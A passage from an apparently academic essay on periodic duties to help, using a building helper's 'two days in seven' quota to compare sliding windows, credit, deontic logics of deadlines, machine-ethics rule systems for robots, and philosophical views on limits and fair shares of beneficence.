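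One repair keeps days as the unit but excuses days on which nobody needed help. For example, if the only person who needs help is a man who receives letters on Mondays and wants someone to read them to him, every day except Monday is excused.

If the auditor deletes the excused days from the log and joins up what is left, a window of seven days becomes a window of seven Mondays. The helper may then skip five Mondays in a row, as they could if the auditor counted opportunities. Alternatively, the auditor could keep the seven-day window and lower the quota only when there are too few suitable days. If a window has $e$ excused days, the requirement becomes

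$$\text{help on at least } \min(k,\,W-e) \text{ days.}$$

Every seven-day window now has one suitable day, so the helper must come every Monday. This protects the man much better, but the helper loses all choice of when to help. The second version seems better if the main worry is that someone will go without help, and the first if it is that a rare need will tie the helper down.

Under either version, a helper who used to say "later" could now say "nobody needed anything", and the auditor would need evidence about the residents to refute it. The tenants' association could therefore require the helper to look for people in need, for example by checking the request book and knocking on a few doors. The helper can do this even when nobody needs help, so the association can set a separate quota for it, such as three rounds in every seven days.

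A separate quota for looking doesn't work well with a quota counted in opportunities. A helper who makes more rounds finds more people in need, and so owes more help. For example, a helper who finds seven needs in five rounds might owe two acts, while one who finds fourteen in ten rounds would owe four. The quota for looking sets a minimum number of rounds, but the helper still has a reason to do no more than that.

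A better rule excuses a day only if the log records that the helper looked for people in need that day and found none. A day on which they stayed away counts as an ordinary idle day, so they can't reduce the quota by avoiding residents. The drawback is that in a week when nobody needs anything, a helper under the $\min(k, W-e)$ version must look every day to be fully excused. This is a small burden if looking means reading a request book, but a large one if it means visiting forty flats. The auditor must also guard against rounds that are too quick to find anyone.

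### Credit for earlier help

A person who helps far more than the quota in one month may feel entitled to do less in the next. Sliding windows allow almost no such credit. Someone who helps on all of days 1 to 7 must still help again by day 13, because the window from day 7 to day 13 would otherwise include only one day of help. Each act stops counting after seven days.

An association that wants to be more flexible could keep an account. With calendar weeks, let $a_n$ be the number of days of help in week $n$, and let $c_{n-1}$ be the credit left from earlier weeks. The helper complies in week $n$ if

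$$c_{n-1} + a_n \ge k,$$

and carries forward

$$c_n = \min(C,\; c_{n-1} + a_n - k),$$

where $C$ is the most credit anyone can hold and the account starts at zero. If $C=0$, this is the ordinary fixed rule.

Even if credit has no upper limit, the auditor can still detect every breach at the end of a week. But unlimited credit permits very long absences. Someone who helps every day for 52 weeks does 364 days of help, which is 260 more than the quota requires. They can then do nothing for 130 weeks, leaving the man who can't read his own letters without help for two and a half years.

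A cap on credit limits how long a helper can be absent. Suppose that $C=4$ and the helper begins a week with full credit. They help on the first two days, take the other five off, use all their credit to take the next two weeks off, and then wait until the last two days of the following week to help again. They have been idle for 5 + 14 + 5 = 24 days, compared with ten without credit.

Ana, who helps only from June to September, would need about 70 days of credit to cover the other eight months. A cap that high might suit a charity that can save what she raises, but for her neighbours even the 24-day absence is probably too long. The cap should depend on how long the people who need help can wait, regardless of how much the helper has already done for them.

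### Doing the minimum and stopping

Even a strict sliding rule without any credit allows the helper to do all the required work at once and then stop until the next period. In engineering research on skippable tasks, a red job must finish on time, while the system may drop a blue job. AlEnawy and Aydin use this pattern, which they call "deeply-red", making the first m jobs in each group of k mandatory and the rest optional.

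Under a quota of two days in seven, the deeply-red helper works on Monday and Tuesday every week and does nothing from Wednesday to Sunday. This satisfies both the fixed rule and the sliding one. Each time the sliding window moves forward a day, it drops one day and gains the same day of the following week, so the total stays at two. After the five idle days, the next Monday is a forced day, because skipping it would leave the window from Tuesday to Monday with only one day of help.

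AlEnawy and Aydin have a good reason to choose this pattern. Their system runs on a battery that it cannot recharge during its mission and that may not hold enough energy for every job, so they skip all the optional jobs to save energy for the mandatory ones. They also schedule the mandatory jobs early so that, if these finish ahead of time, the processor can run later jobs more slowly and use less power. Their performance measure is based on how many windows fall short, so an optional job improves it only by helping to prevent a shortfall.

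Optional help does have value for the residents. Somebody who needs a prescription fetched on Wednesday still needs it after the helper has met the quota. The log of acts doesn't show whether the helper has other work from Wednesday onwards, in which case the pattern may be a sensible division of the week, or is sitting idle in the lobby and withholding help that would take very little effort.

The scheduler that Choi and colleagues propose gives a job a lower priority when the task has met its most recent deadlines, and the highest priority after a set number of consecutive misses. One of their examples allows five misses in seven runs, as the helper's quota does, and moves the task to the highest priority after two misses in a row. A low-priority job can still run if the processor has time for it. A helper designed this way would put residents ahead of other work after two days in a row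 without helping, and would keep helping when it had nothing more urgent to do, even after meeting the quota.

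## Windowed duties in deontic logic and in AI systems

If the helper in the apartment building misses a window, the residents will want to know which day's omission was at fault and what the helper owes them now. A scheduler only has to choose which job to run next, so it doesn't address these questions. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition, can be used to state both precisely. It adds operators to ordinary logic, so that $O\,p$ means "it ought to be that $p$", and $O\,p$ can be true even when $p$ is false. Computer scientists therefore use it for rules that a system should follow but might break. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum call these "soft" constraints in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*. They also stress that what ought to be differs from what someone ought to do. It ought to be that the man with poor sight knows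 what his letters say, but the quota concerns what the helper ought to do.

### Three kinds of timed obligation

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations. A punctual obligation must be met at once, a maintenance obligation at every moment until a deadline, and an achievement obligation at least once before the deadline. In their example of pandemic rules, someone who tests positive has a maintenance obligation to stay in quarantine until they test negative, and an achievement obligation to report the quarantine at some point before the negative test. Anyone who is breaking quarantine has a punctual obligation, at each moment of the breach, not to report that they are in it.

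For a single window, the helper's quota is an achievement obligation, since they must complete two days of help by the end of the seventh day. Under the sliding rule, a new window begins every morning, and with it a new achievement obligation, so from day 7 on seven of them are always running at once. They all come from a standing maintenance obligation, which requires that at the end of every day from day 7 until the contract ends, the last seven days include at least two days of help.

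*Meeting the Deadline* (Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, 2005) mentions a simpler case, "repetitive obligations" such as monthly mortgage payments, and points out that the obligation to pay the rent is a different obligation each month. A quota for calendar weeks likewise creates a separate obligation each week. Under a sliding quota the obligations overlap, so one day of help can count towards seven of them, whereas a rent payment counts towards only one month.

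Research on software agents also deals with duties that can be put off indefinitely. In *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013) consider a norm that a seller must give a receipt to anyone who pays. Without a deadline, they argue, the seller never violates the norm, because she can always say she will do it later. They therefore specify a norm by the condition that triggers it, the result to achieve, and the time allowed.

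The sliding quota fits this form if each day of help triggers the next obligation:

$$\text{if you help today, help on } k \text{ more days within the next } W \text{ days,}$$

together with a requirement to help on $k$ of the first $W$ days. To see that this is the same rule, take any window and look for the last day of help before it began. By the time the window ends, at least $W$ days have passed since then, so the $k$ further days of help must all lie inside the window. If there was no earlier day of help, the requirement for the first $W$ days does the same work. Conversely, the $W$ days after any day of help are themselves a window, so the quota requires $k$ days of help in them.

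Hindriks and van Riemsdijk noticed that repeated triggers can shift a deadline. If an alarm means that everyone must leave within ten minutes, the deadline shouldn't move back for as long as the alarm keeps ringing, so the first trigger blocks the later ones. If a person announces that everyone must leave within ten minutes and repeats this two minutes later, the new announcement arguably replaces the old deadline. Neither rule works for the quota, which needs each day of help to set a separate deadline. If each day of help cancelled the previous deadline, someone who helped on days 1, 7, 13 and so on would never be late but would still break the quota. If the deadline set on day 1 blocked all others until the helper had met it, they could help on days 1, 2, 8, 14 and 15, with only one day of help between days 3 and 9.

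### Defining an obligation by its violation

Dignum, Broersen and their co-authors tried to define what it is to be under a deadline. They write $O_a(\rho \le \delta)$ for "agent $a$ must achieve $\rho$ before $\delta$ occurs", and $\mathit{Viol}(a)$ for "$a$ is in violation". Their logic considers all the ways in which events could continue from the present moment. On their simpler definition, $O_a(\rho \le \delta)$ holds if, in every possible future,

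$$\text{whenever } \delta \text{ occurs and } a \text{ has not brought about } \rho \text{ by then, } \mathit{Viol}(a) \text{ holds at that moment.}$$

This definition has an odd consequence. Suppose a neighbour is certain to carry Ruth's shopping upstairs before Sunday. No possible future contains a Sunday on which the shopping is still downstairs, so the condition is trivially satisfied, and the neighbour was therefore obliged to carry it. As Dignum and colleagues put it, the fact that an agent will achieve something implies that he must achieve it. They suggest that the definition captures only half of the link between failure and violation, because it ensures that every failure brings a violation but not that every violation comes from a failure.

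Their revised definition adds the other half. It requires that the deadline eventually arrive and that no violation occur before it. It also requires that either the agent acted in time and no violation follows, or the agent did not and the violation lasts forever. This reduces the oddity but doesn't remove it. The revised formula is still true of an agent who owed nothing if, in every future, the deadline arrives, the agent has acted by then and nobody ever records a violation.

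A helper's log records whether she met the quota, but not whether she had a duty to meet it. A neighbour who likes to carry shopping on Mondays and Thursdays will meet the quota every week, though she owes the residents nothing. If she stops, the monitor will report a breach even though she has wronged nobody. The auditor therefore needs a separate record of who is bound by the quota and why, such as the caretaker's contract.

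Soldà and colleagues' logic, DeoTEL, starts from stated norms rather than deriving obligations from patterns of behaviour. It uses a device called a repeater to carry each norm from one time step to the next until a stopping condition occurs. For a maintenance obligation, the repeater generates a new punctual obligation at every step. For an achievement obligation, it generates none until the person does what is required or the deadline arrives, when the obligation appears once, as fulfilled or violated.

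This design is meant to make it possible to count the obligations a person has met or broken. In a logic where obligations apply to whole formulas about time, an obligation to pay by January entails an obligation to pay by every later date. A person who pays in January fulfils all of these, so there is no clear count. The helper's quota of two days in any seven would cause the same problem. It entails two days in each calendar week and at least one day in any six, so a single missed errand could break several duties that nobody had imposed.

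Their template for achievement obligations isn't quite enough for a quota above one. If the goal is "two days of help in days 1 to 7", the punctual obligation appears only on day 7, when a helper who has done nothing can no longer meet the quota. The designer also needs a way to find the last day each act can be done in time.

### When help becomes compulsory

Let $h_t$ be the number of days of help among the $W-1$ days before day $t$:

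$$h_t = \sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t-1} x_i.$$

The window that ends today consists of those days and today. If $h_t \ge k$, the helper has already met the quota for this window and may rest. If $h_t = k-1$, the helper must help today to meet it, so today is a forced day. If $h_t < k-1$, the helper will miss the quota even by helping today.

If the window ending today already has $k$ days of help, the helper can rest today and still satisfy every later window by helping daily from tomorrow, so only that window needs checking. No window ends during the first $W-1$ days, but the same formula works if we count every day before day 1 as a day of help. For example, a helper who has done nothing by the morning of day 6 has $h_6 = 1$, from the imaginary help on day 0, so days 6 and 7 are both forced.

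Two helpers each have a quota of two days in any seven. Both help on days 1 and 2 and then rest. The prompt helper helps again on days 8 and 9, and the late helper on days 9 and 10.

| Day | $h_t$, prompt helper | What happens | $h_t$, late helper | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | free day, rests | 2 | free day, rests |
| 8 | 1 | forced day, helps | 1 | forced day, rests; days 2 to 8 fall short |
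| 9 | 1 | forced day, helps | 0 | helps, but days 3 to 9 fall short |
| 10 | 2 | free day, rests | 1 | forced day, helps |
| 11 | 2 | free day, rests | 2 | free day, rests |

The late helper does the same amount of work one day later but falls short in two windows. A helper who had spaced their help better would have fallen short in only one. For example, someone who works on days 1 and 6, has to rest on day 8 and helps on day 9 falls short only in the window from day 2 to day 8, because the next window includes both day 6 and day 9.

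A helper who helps only on forced days repeats the same pattern every week, because each forced day comes exactly $W$ days after an earlier day of help. They can break this pattern by helping on a free day. One errand on any day from day 3 to day 7 makes day 8 a free day.

The test uses only the past log, so the helper can apply it in the morning, while there is still time to act. This timing matters in the logic of Dignum and colleagues, who assume that acting takes one time step. Under both of their definitions, an agent whose deadline has arrived is in violation, even if the required result is true at that moment.

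### Which omission was the wrong one

The late helper did nothing on days 3 through 8. The omission on day 8 seems to be the wrong one, because after each earlier omission the helper could still comply fully. This is compatible with Portmore's judgement that Carlos did not have to visit his grandmother on any particular day. If the week ended on Sunday, he did have to go that Sunday, but only because he had not gone earlier in the week.

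But suppose the late helper spent day 8 in bed with a fever. It would be harsh to blame them for not helping that day, since they couldn't, and the quota didn't require any help on days 3 to 7. Nobody did anything wrong if we judge each day separately, yet a resident went without help they were due under the rule. It is more reasonable to say that the helper took a risk by leaving the work until it could no longer wait. How serious that was depends on what they could expect. Resting for those five days was poor planning if they knew they had an operation coming up, but if the illness was sudden, they may just have had bad luck.

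Delaying a duty can also bring it into conflict with another. In the pandemic example of Soldà and colleagues, a person who puts off reporting their quarantine until the day of the negative test, and has left quarantine by then, both must and must not make the report. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction, but DeoTEL accepts it as long as the record shows whether the person made the report, and therefore which obligation they broke. The helper could face a similar conflict if the building's rules forbade errands on the day of a fire inspection and they had to help that day, even though they could have helped the day before.

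An association that fines the helper for each breach must decide what to count. The late helper left two windows short, but one extra errand on day 8 would have repaired both. A helper who stopped after day 2 would have left seven windows short by the end of day 14, though errands on days 8 and 9 would have prevented this. The number of short windows partly reflects how long the shortfall lasted, so if the association wants to know how much help was missing, it should count the fewest extra days of help that would have made the log comply.

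### When nobody needs help on a forced day

The two ways of excusing days described earlier give different results in this case. Suppose that on day 8 nobody in the building needs anything, and that the helper checked and recorded this. If the auditor deletes day 8 from the log, days 9 and 10 become the forced days, and the late helper has complied. If the auditor keeps the seven-day window and lowers the quota to $\min(k, W-e)$, the window from day 2 to day 8 has one excused day and still requires $\min(2, 6) = 2$ days of help. The late helper helped on only one, so they are in breach, even though they could not have helped anyone on the last day.

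The fairer result depends on whether the helper could have known about the quiet day in advance. If the residents had announced a trip for day 8, the last useful day of that window was day 7, and it's reasonable to hold the helper to it. If the quiet day came as a surprise, deleting it seems kinder, although the residents then wait longer for help. A cautious helper can avoid the question by treating the day before a forced day as the deadline.

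Dignum and colleagues discuss a more abstract version of the problem, an obligation to achieve something impossible. One option is to say that no such obligation can exist. The other, which both of their definitions follow, is to accept that it can exist and will certainly be violated at the deadline. That approach is sound for a logic, but a tenants' association would probably not want to discipline a caretaker for failing to do something impossible.

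They also ask what happens if someone else does the job. In their example, someone who has to write a paper's introduction delays so long that a co-author writes it. This meets an obligation that the introduction should exist, but not a personal obligation to write it. Expressing the personal obligation requires an operator for "$a$ sees to it that". The quota is personal, because $x_t$ records only what the helper does. If Ruth's nephew carries up her shopping on the morning of day 8, the helper still has to find another errand before the evening.

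### What the helper owes after a breach

Help given after a window has closed cannot meet the quota for that window, but the helper may still owe the missing help. Writers on deadlines treat whether an obligation persists after its deadline as one of the main ways in which obligations differ. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (2007) makes this persistence one of the parameters of its classification, along with sanctions and the distinction between maintenance and achievement. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk illustrate the difference with a debt, which a person still has to pay after the due date, and a wedding cake, which there is no point in delivering after the wedding.

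Some errands in the building are like the debt and others are like the cake. A prescription fetched a day late is still useful, but a letter about Tuesday's appointment is not much use on Wednesday. If missed help lapses like the cake, the late helper is back in good standing on day 10, when the last seven days again include two days of help. If it persists like the debt, the helper owes one more day on top of the quota, perhaps on day 11.

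Lapsing has a serious weakness. Because the quota covers only the last $W$ days, a helper who returns after an absence of any length needs only two consecutive days of help to satisfy the current window. But a debt that never lapses can become pointless. After ten weeks away the helper would owe about 20 extra days, and by then many of the people who needed help will have found it elsewhere or gone without. An association could reasonably let the debt run for a few weeks and handle longer absences another way, such as by replacing the helper.

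The duty could also require something different as compensation. Soldà and colleagues add a rule that anyone who violates the quarantine obligation must pay a fine by the end of the month. As they write it, several days of violation in one month trigger the same obligation, so a single payment after the last of them satisfies it. A similar rule for the helper would require one act of compensation a month, however many windows the helper had missed. This avoids penalizing one omission twice, but it gives a helper who has already missed one window little reason to avoid missing the next.

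After a breach, the original duty should continue, whatever else the helper owes. DeoTEL's maintenance obligations continue after the first violation until a separate rule cancels them, as when a lockdown ends. The revised definition of Dignum and colleagues ends the obligation at the deadline and makes the violation permanent. They admit that this fits poorly with the common practice of letting people make up for a violation. It would be sensible to keep the helper's breach in the log permanently but let the helper make up for it.

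### Duties to help in machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics have encoded duties to help in several ways. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen describe a situation by listing the possible actions, each action's consequences and goals, and the people each of these affects. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. An action is permissible if it uses no one as a means without also treating them as an end. Under this model, Bob may leave Alice to drown because he isn't using her as a means.

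To deal with this, they add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. If several actions benefit equally many, the agent may choose any of them. In their model, rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits her and refusing has no goal, so Bob must now rescue her.

The result depends on how the modeller describes the refusal. Suppose Bob refuses because he wants an afternoon's rest, which benefits him. Each action then has a goal that benefits exactly one person, so the principle leaves him free to choose. It depends on the number of people, not on how much each one gains or loses.

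Lindner and Bentzen say that they deal with Kant's wide duties only in part. Their model can't handle his example of a person who neglects his talents. If Bob could become a great artist but prefers to enjoy life, both choices benefit only Bob, so the principle treats them the same. The model also evaluates each situation separately, with no record of earlier choices. If an errand would benefit two residents and resting would benefit only the helper, the helper must do the errand every time, with none of the latitude that Kant allowed. If the numbers are equal, the helper may rest every time, however often they have refused before.

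*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) uses Kant's test of universal law instead. Its logic evaluates maxims of the form "I will do this act for this purpose", so it can distinguish a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life from a murderer who makes the same cut. A maxim is impermissible if an agent contradicts herself by willing both the maxim and a world in which everyone acts on it.

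One of Olson's proofs concerns an agent called Karli, who helps nobody in order to have time for leisure. The proof takes as facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help from others. If everyone who wants leisure helps nobody, then nobody helps Karli, and she isn't alive. But she has to be alive to will anything. So she wills both that she is alive and that she is not, and her maxim is impermissible. Olson concludes that Karli must help at least one agent.

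This derivation yields a duty to help from premises that don't mention one, but the duty is very weak. The formula requires only that Karli help at least one person. It has no dates, so one errand in a lifetime would satisfy it. It also keeps the original maxim's purpose, so, read literally, Karli must help someone for the sake of her own leisure. Olson describes imperfect duties as commanding an act "sometimes, and to some extent", but gives no number or period. Handling expressions such as "few" and "most", which a rule about most weeks would need, remains future work.

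Adding dates would change the argument as well as the conclusion. If Karli's maxim were to help nobody this week, then in a world where everyone did the same, some people, such as infants and the very sick, would die, but a healthy adult could survive. Olson notes that people need help only at some times and places. So whether the shorter maxim leads to a contradiction depends on how long Karli herself can last without help, which is a fact about her condition that cannot be derived from the logic.

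### Rules that respond to a need

Both of those projects try to derive what an agent should do from a general principle. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) instead start from specific rules that experts have agreed on, and build software that makes a robot follow them. The rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural matters, and each has the form "if this condition holds, do this, unless that condition holds, in which case do that". A rule can have several exceptions, and the last one whose condition is true takes priority. A rule can also include a delay or a time limit, with a fallback action if the robot misses the limit.

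The researchers' main example is a humanoid robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient stops exercising during a training session, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already encouraged the patient, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The researchers link the basic rule and the encouragement to beneficence, and the later exceptions to autonomy, dignity and the avoidance of harm.

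The enforcement software runs alongside the robot, compares the situation with the rules and changes the robot's behaviour when necessary, whereas a monitor only reports. De Sanctis and her co-authors tested it in simulation and on a real robot, and found that it kept the robot within the rules with negligible delay. This is good evidence that a robot can follow such rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules require enough help. The rules specify how the robot should respond to particular conditions and don't set its overall goals.

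None of this work gives an agent a quota of help. Lindner and Bentzen's model has no history in which to count, and Olson's duty has no period. The exercise rule includes a count, but the patient has to reach the expected number of repetitions, not the robot. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026), from the same group as the care robot, illustrates its method with a firefighting drone. The drone sounds an alarm when its camera starts, but flies home if a person is nearby, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees. That rule depends only on the present situation. These are only a few examples from machine ethics, and a robot with a quota of help may exist elsewhere.

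### One case under both kinds of rule

Suppose a resident asks for help on each of the first five days, nobody asks on days 6 to 10, and the helper has repairs to do in the lobby every day. The helper does the repairs and refuses every request.

| Rule | Required in days 1 to 7 | First breach |
|---|---|---|
| Help on the day when someone asks | help on each of days 1 to 5 | day 1 |
| Help when someone asks, unless you have other work | nothing | none |
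| Help on two days in any seven | help on any two days | day 7 |

A rule without exceptions protects the residents best, but it gives the helper no latitude and no time for repairs. The exception for other work makes the rule bearable, but it also lets the helper refuse every day, like the elder-care robot that keeps putting off a favour. Of the three, only the quota lets the helper refuse some requests but not all.

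However, the quota does not force the helper to act until days 6 and 7, when nobody is asking for help. If the auditor lowers the quota only when a window has too few suitable days, the helper is in breach on day 7, which seems right, since they had five chances. If the auditor deletes the days without requests, the helper can wait until days 11 and 12. The quota also does not specify which of the five requests deserved an answer, so a helper could satisfy it by carrying a newspaper upstairs on days 1 and 2 and leave someone without medicine on day 3.

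A rule that depends on requests, like the request book in the lobby, misses people who don't ask. A helper who has received no requests by a forced day at least has a reason to knock on their doors.

The format that De Sanctis and colleagues use would allow a designer to combine the two. Its conditions can include numerical comparisons, so one of them could refer to the log. For a quota of two days in seven, the combined rule might be:

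1. If a resident asks for help, help them that day,
2. unless you have other work, in which case you may decline,
3. unless you have helped on fewer than two of the previous six days, in which case help them anyway.

The third line overrides the excuse in the second because the last true exception takes priority. In the example, where the log starts empty, the helper must accept the requests on days 1 and 2 and may decline those on days 3, 4 and 5. They no longer wait for a forced day, when there may be nobody left to help. But they lose some freedom to choose when to help, since whoever asks first while the log is short has a claim to help that day. On day 8, the log is short again but nobody asks, so the rule requires nothing. The designer would still have to add a duty to look for someone to help.

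## How the quota and the window can be justified

Two days in seven has so far been only an example. The same rules would work with one day or five, so a helper who must follow them can reasonably ask why the quota is two days and the window is a week. The answer depends partly on what the quota counts.

### What to count

The helper's log counts days with at least one errand. An association could instead measure hours, money, the burden on the helper or the good done for the residents. In *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, Barry and Lawford-Smith ask when a person has done enough for people in severe need. They argue that neither the good she has done nor the burden she has borne is enough to determine this on its own.

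They argue against counting only the good done by imagining a woman whose blood contains a rare antibody. Her donations save many hundreds of lives and require almost no sacrifice from her. If a duty to help ended once a person had done enough good, she could soon refuse to give blood ever again, which seems unreasonable. They argue against counting only the sacrifice by describing someone who gives 15 percent of her income to save a person when she should have known that others would save him anyway. She has given up a lot, but they think she hasn't satisfied her duty.

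Cost also needs a definition. If it means loss of happiness, a wealthy miser could meet his quota with one small gift that he hates making, while a doctor who loves volunteering in war zones would earn no credit. Barry and Lawford-Smith therefore count the money, time and effort people give and the bodily harm they suffer, whether or not they mind. They adjust for circumstances, so 100 dollars from a poor person counts for more than 100 from a rich one. But they base this on a shared sense of how hard such a gift should be, not on how hard a particular donor finds it. On this view, a caretaker who enjoys company earns as much credit for reading a letter aloud as one who would rather be alone.

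Help can count toward the quota even when the helper's main motive is selfish. Someone who gives mainly to win admiration, for example, still intends to help. But a businessman whose failed investment happens to benefit poor people gets no credit, because he neither intended nor foresaw the benefit.

Each unit requires different evidence and has its own loophole.

| Unit | What the auditor has to know | A cheap way to meet the quota |
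|---|---|---|
| Acts, or days with an act | which errands the helper did | choose the smallest errands |
| Hours | when each errand began and ended | work slowly |
| Money | what the helper paid, and to whom | be rich enough not to notice the expense |
| Cost to the helper | the helper's circumstances | do something costly but nearly useless |
| Good done | how much each resident benefited | do one very valuable thing and stop |

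Acts are the easiest to count, and they suit the blood donor better than cost or benefit does. If she owes one donation every three months, she still owes the next one however many people her first one saved. Under a quota of cost, she would owe donations without limit because each one costs her so little.

Because acts differ in size, an association could set a minimum for each, such as twenty minutes' work or an errand from a list the residents have drawn up. It could also refuse to count wasteful help. Barry and Lawford-Smith compare one donor who gives to a university that is already rich, another who gives to an effective campaign for equal pay in Canada, and a third who gives to the most effective charity against malaria. They are intrigued by the proposal that only the malaria donor has satisfied her duty, but they don't defend it. They also suggest that an inefficient donor may still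 owe the shortfall. In the apartment building, the association could give no credit for a minor errand while a more urgent request is waiting, but the auditor would then need a record of the requests.

### A limit on total sacrifice

One way to choose a quota is to decide how much a helper must give up before they may stop. Any stopping point is hard to defend, because the next act of help usually requires so little sacrifice.

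In *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness*, Cullity (1994) starts from a sum so large that a person may refuse to spend it on saving one life. If she keeps giving smaller amounts to aid agencies, her gifts will eventually add up to that sum, and by then she may have saved a hundred people. Cullity asks what she should do about the hundred-and-first. Saving him costs no more than saving any of the others, and refusing so small a sacrifice seems unkind.

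Suppose, for example, that she has 100,000 dollars, that it costs 200 dollars to save a life, and that she may let someone die if saving them would take at least a fifth of what she has. After saving a hundred people, she has spent 20,000 dollars. If saving one person had cost that much at the start, she could have refused. But the next 200 dollars is only a four-hundredth of the 80,000 she has left. If she judges each case without counting what she has already given, she may not stop until she has 1,000 dollars left. By then she has saved 495 people and given away 99 percent of her money.

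Cullity (1995), in *Moral character and the iteration problem*, calls the approach that leads to this result iterative, since it treats each person in need as if he were the only one. The alternative, which he calls aggregative, is to add up the helper's sacrifices and allow the helper to stop when the total is large enough. Cullity thinks intuition favours the aggregative approach, and he treats this as evidence for it but not as proof.

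Errands are less urgent than saving lives, but they add up in the same way. If each takes 20 minutes and 40 people ask every day, a helper who judged each request separately could spend more than 13 hours a day on errands. A quota avoids this because what the helper owes today depends on what they have done on other days.

Saying that people may give extra weight to their own interests isn't enough. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, points out that the problem returns as long as they must make a trivial sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe for someone else. Enough trivial sacrifices add up to an extreme one, however much extra weight people give their own interests.

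Cullity's own solution appeals to what a duty to help presupposes. If it is wrong for you to have something, your interest in having it can't be a good reason to require me to provide it. But morality can require me to help you with a friendship or a lifelong project, for instance by passing on information that would reunite you with a dear friend. So it can't be wrong to have such things, and a duty that obliged everyone to give them up would undermine the reasons for that duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* objects that Cullity seems to confuse what is right with what is good. If I give 1,000 dollars to people much poorer than I am and they spend it on pleasures, they gain more than I would have, even if it is wrong to spend money that way. And if Cullity's argument succeeds, it shows only that there is a limit, not where it lies.

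Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, also adds sacrifices together. In *Up and Down with Aggregation* (2008), he names Cullity's 1995 paper as his main influence here. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes an earlier book in which Hooker requires people to help those in greater need even if their sacrifices become significant when added together. The limit is therefore also a minimum, because people must keep helping until their total sacrifice is significant. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020), Hooker measures this sacrifice over a whole life.

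A lifetime total doesn't determine a window. Suppose that 5,200 hours over 50 years is a significant sacrifice. Ana could reach that total by giving two hours a week throughout, or by giving nothing for 40 years and then ten hours a week for the last ten years. The second plan may be easier for her if she has young children now and expects to retire later. An association that wants two hours every week therefore needs a further reason, such as the residents' need for regular help.

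A limit on sacrifice also excuses a refusal only if the person refuses because of the limit. In his 1995 paper, Cullity describes a racist who has already sacrificed enough to be allowed to stop, but who refuses to save the next person because that person is black. She still acts callously. A helper in the building who had met the quota could do the same, and nobody could tell from the log that anything was wrong.

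### A fair share of the need

A quota can also be set by dividing the total need among the people who can meet it. The philosopher Liam Murphy proposes that each person must do only as much as she would have to if everyone else did their duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main concern is fairness, since one person's duty shouldn't become heavier because other people neglect theirs.

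Suppose the building now has twelve helpers and its residents have 60 needs in 30 days, each of which takes one act to meet. A fair share is five acts per helper, or one every six days on average. The association can work this out by counting helpers and requests, without deciding how much sacrifice is significant.

However, an equal number of acts may not be an equal burden. Suppose that six of the helpers take half an hour over each errand and the other six, who are older, take an hour. If everyone does five errands, the younger helpers work two and a half hours each and the older ones work five hours each, for a total of 45 hours. If everyone instead works the same number of hours, each helper works three hours and twenty minutes, with the younger ones doing about 6.7 errands each and the older ones about 3.3, and the total falls to 40 hours. Equal hours are fairer and more efficient here,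 but they require the auditor to keep track of time.

The division also doesn't determine how long the window should be. "Five days in any thirty" and "one day in any six" both require a fair share, but the first permits 25 idle days in a row and the second only five. A fair share can be very demanding. With 600 needs instead of 60, each helper would owe 50 acts in 30 days, so the association might still need a separate limit on sacrifice.

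### How quickly needs lapse

The needs of the people being helped can justify a particular window. If help stops being useful after a few days, a longer window lets the helper comply with the duty and still arrive too late.

Suppose the man with poor sight receives letters in Portuguese, and only one of the twelve helpers reads Portuguese. Each letter needs a reply within four days, counting the day it arrives, and he doesn't tell anyone when one has come. To be sure of reading every letter in time, that helper must visit him on at least one day in any four consecutive days. That averages 7.5 days in 30, which is 50% more than her fair share of five. Even if he receives only five letters in that time, she has to make some visits when there is nothing to read.

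If she visits only on days 6, 12, 18 and so on, she does her fair share but misses any letter that arrives on day 7, because it lapses at the end of day 10. If she visits every four days, she can fairly complain that she is doing more than the others. The man could relieve her by leaving a note in the lobby when a letter comes, since five letters would then take at most five visits. If he can't, the other helpers could take over something else she does for the building. If neither is possible, his need should probably take priority, because a few extra visits matter less than a missed hospital appointment.

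This reasoning can't be the whole justification, because it sets no limit on the helper's burden. If needs lapsed within an hour, the helper would have to stay in the building all day. The association would then have to weigh the residents' losses against the helper's, and might have to accept that some needs would go unmet.

A rota removes the conflict for needs that any of the twelve can meet. If two helpers are on duty each day and each meets one need, the group can meet 60 needs in 30 days, and each helper works one day in six. The association can apply the six-day window to each helper and the four-day limit to the group. This works only if needs arise fairly evenly. If 15 arise on the same day, the helpers on duty can meet eight of them within four days, and the other seven lapse unless someone does extra work.

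### When half the helpers default

Now suppose that any helper can meet any of the 60 needs, but six of the twelve helpers do nothing all month. The table compares three views of what the other six owe, assuming each errand takes half an hour.

| What each of the six owes | Errands each | Needs met | Needs unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair share | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Help up to a limit of four hours a month | 8 | 48 | 12 |
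| Enough to replace the defaulters | 10 | 60 | 0 |

Murphy's view implies that they owe only five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to this view, in which two people could save a third for 20 dollars but one refuses to pay his half. Murphy's principle would let the other keep her money and leave the third person to die, although she could save him for only 20 dollars.

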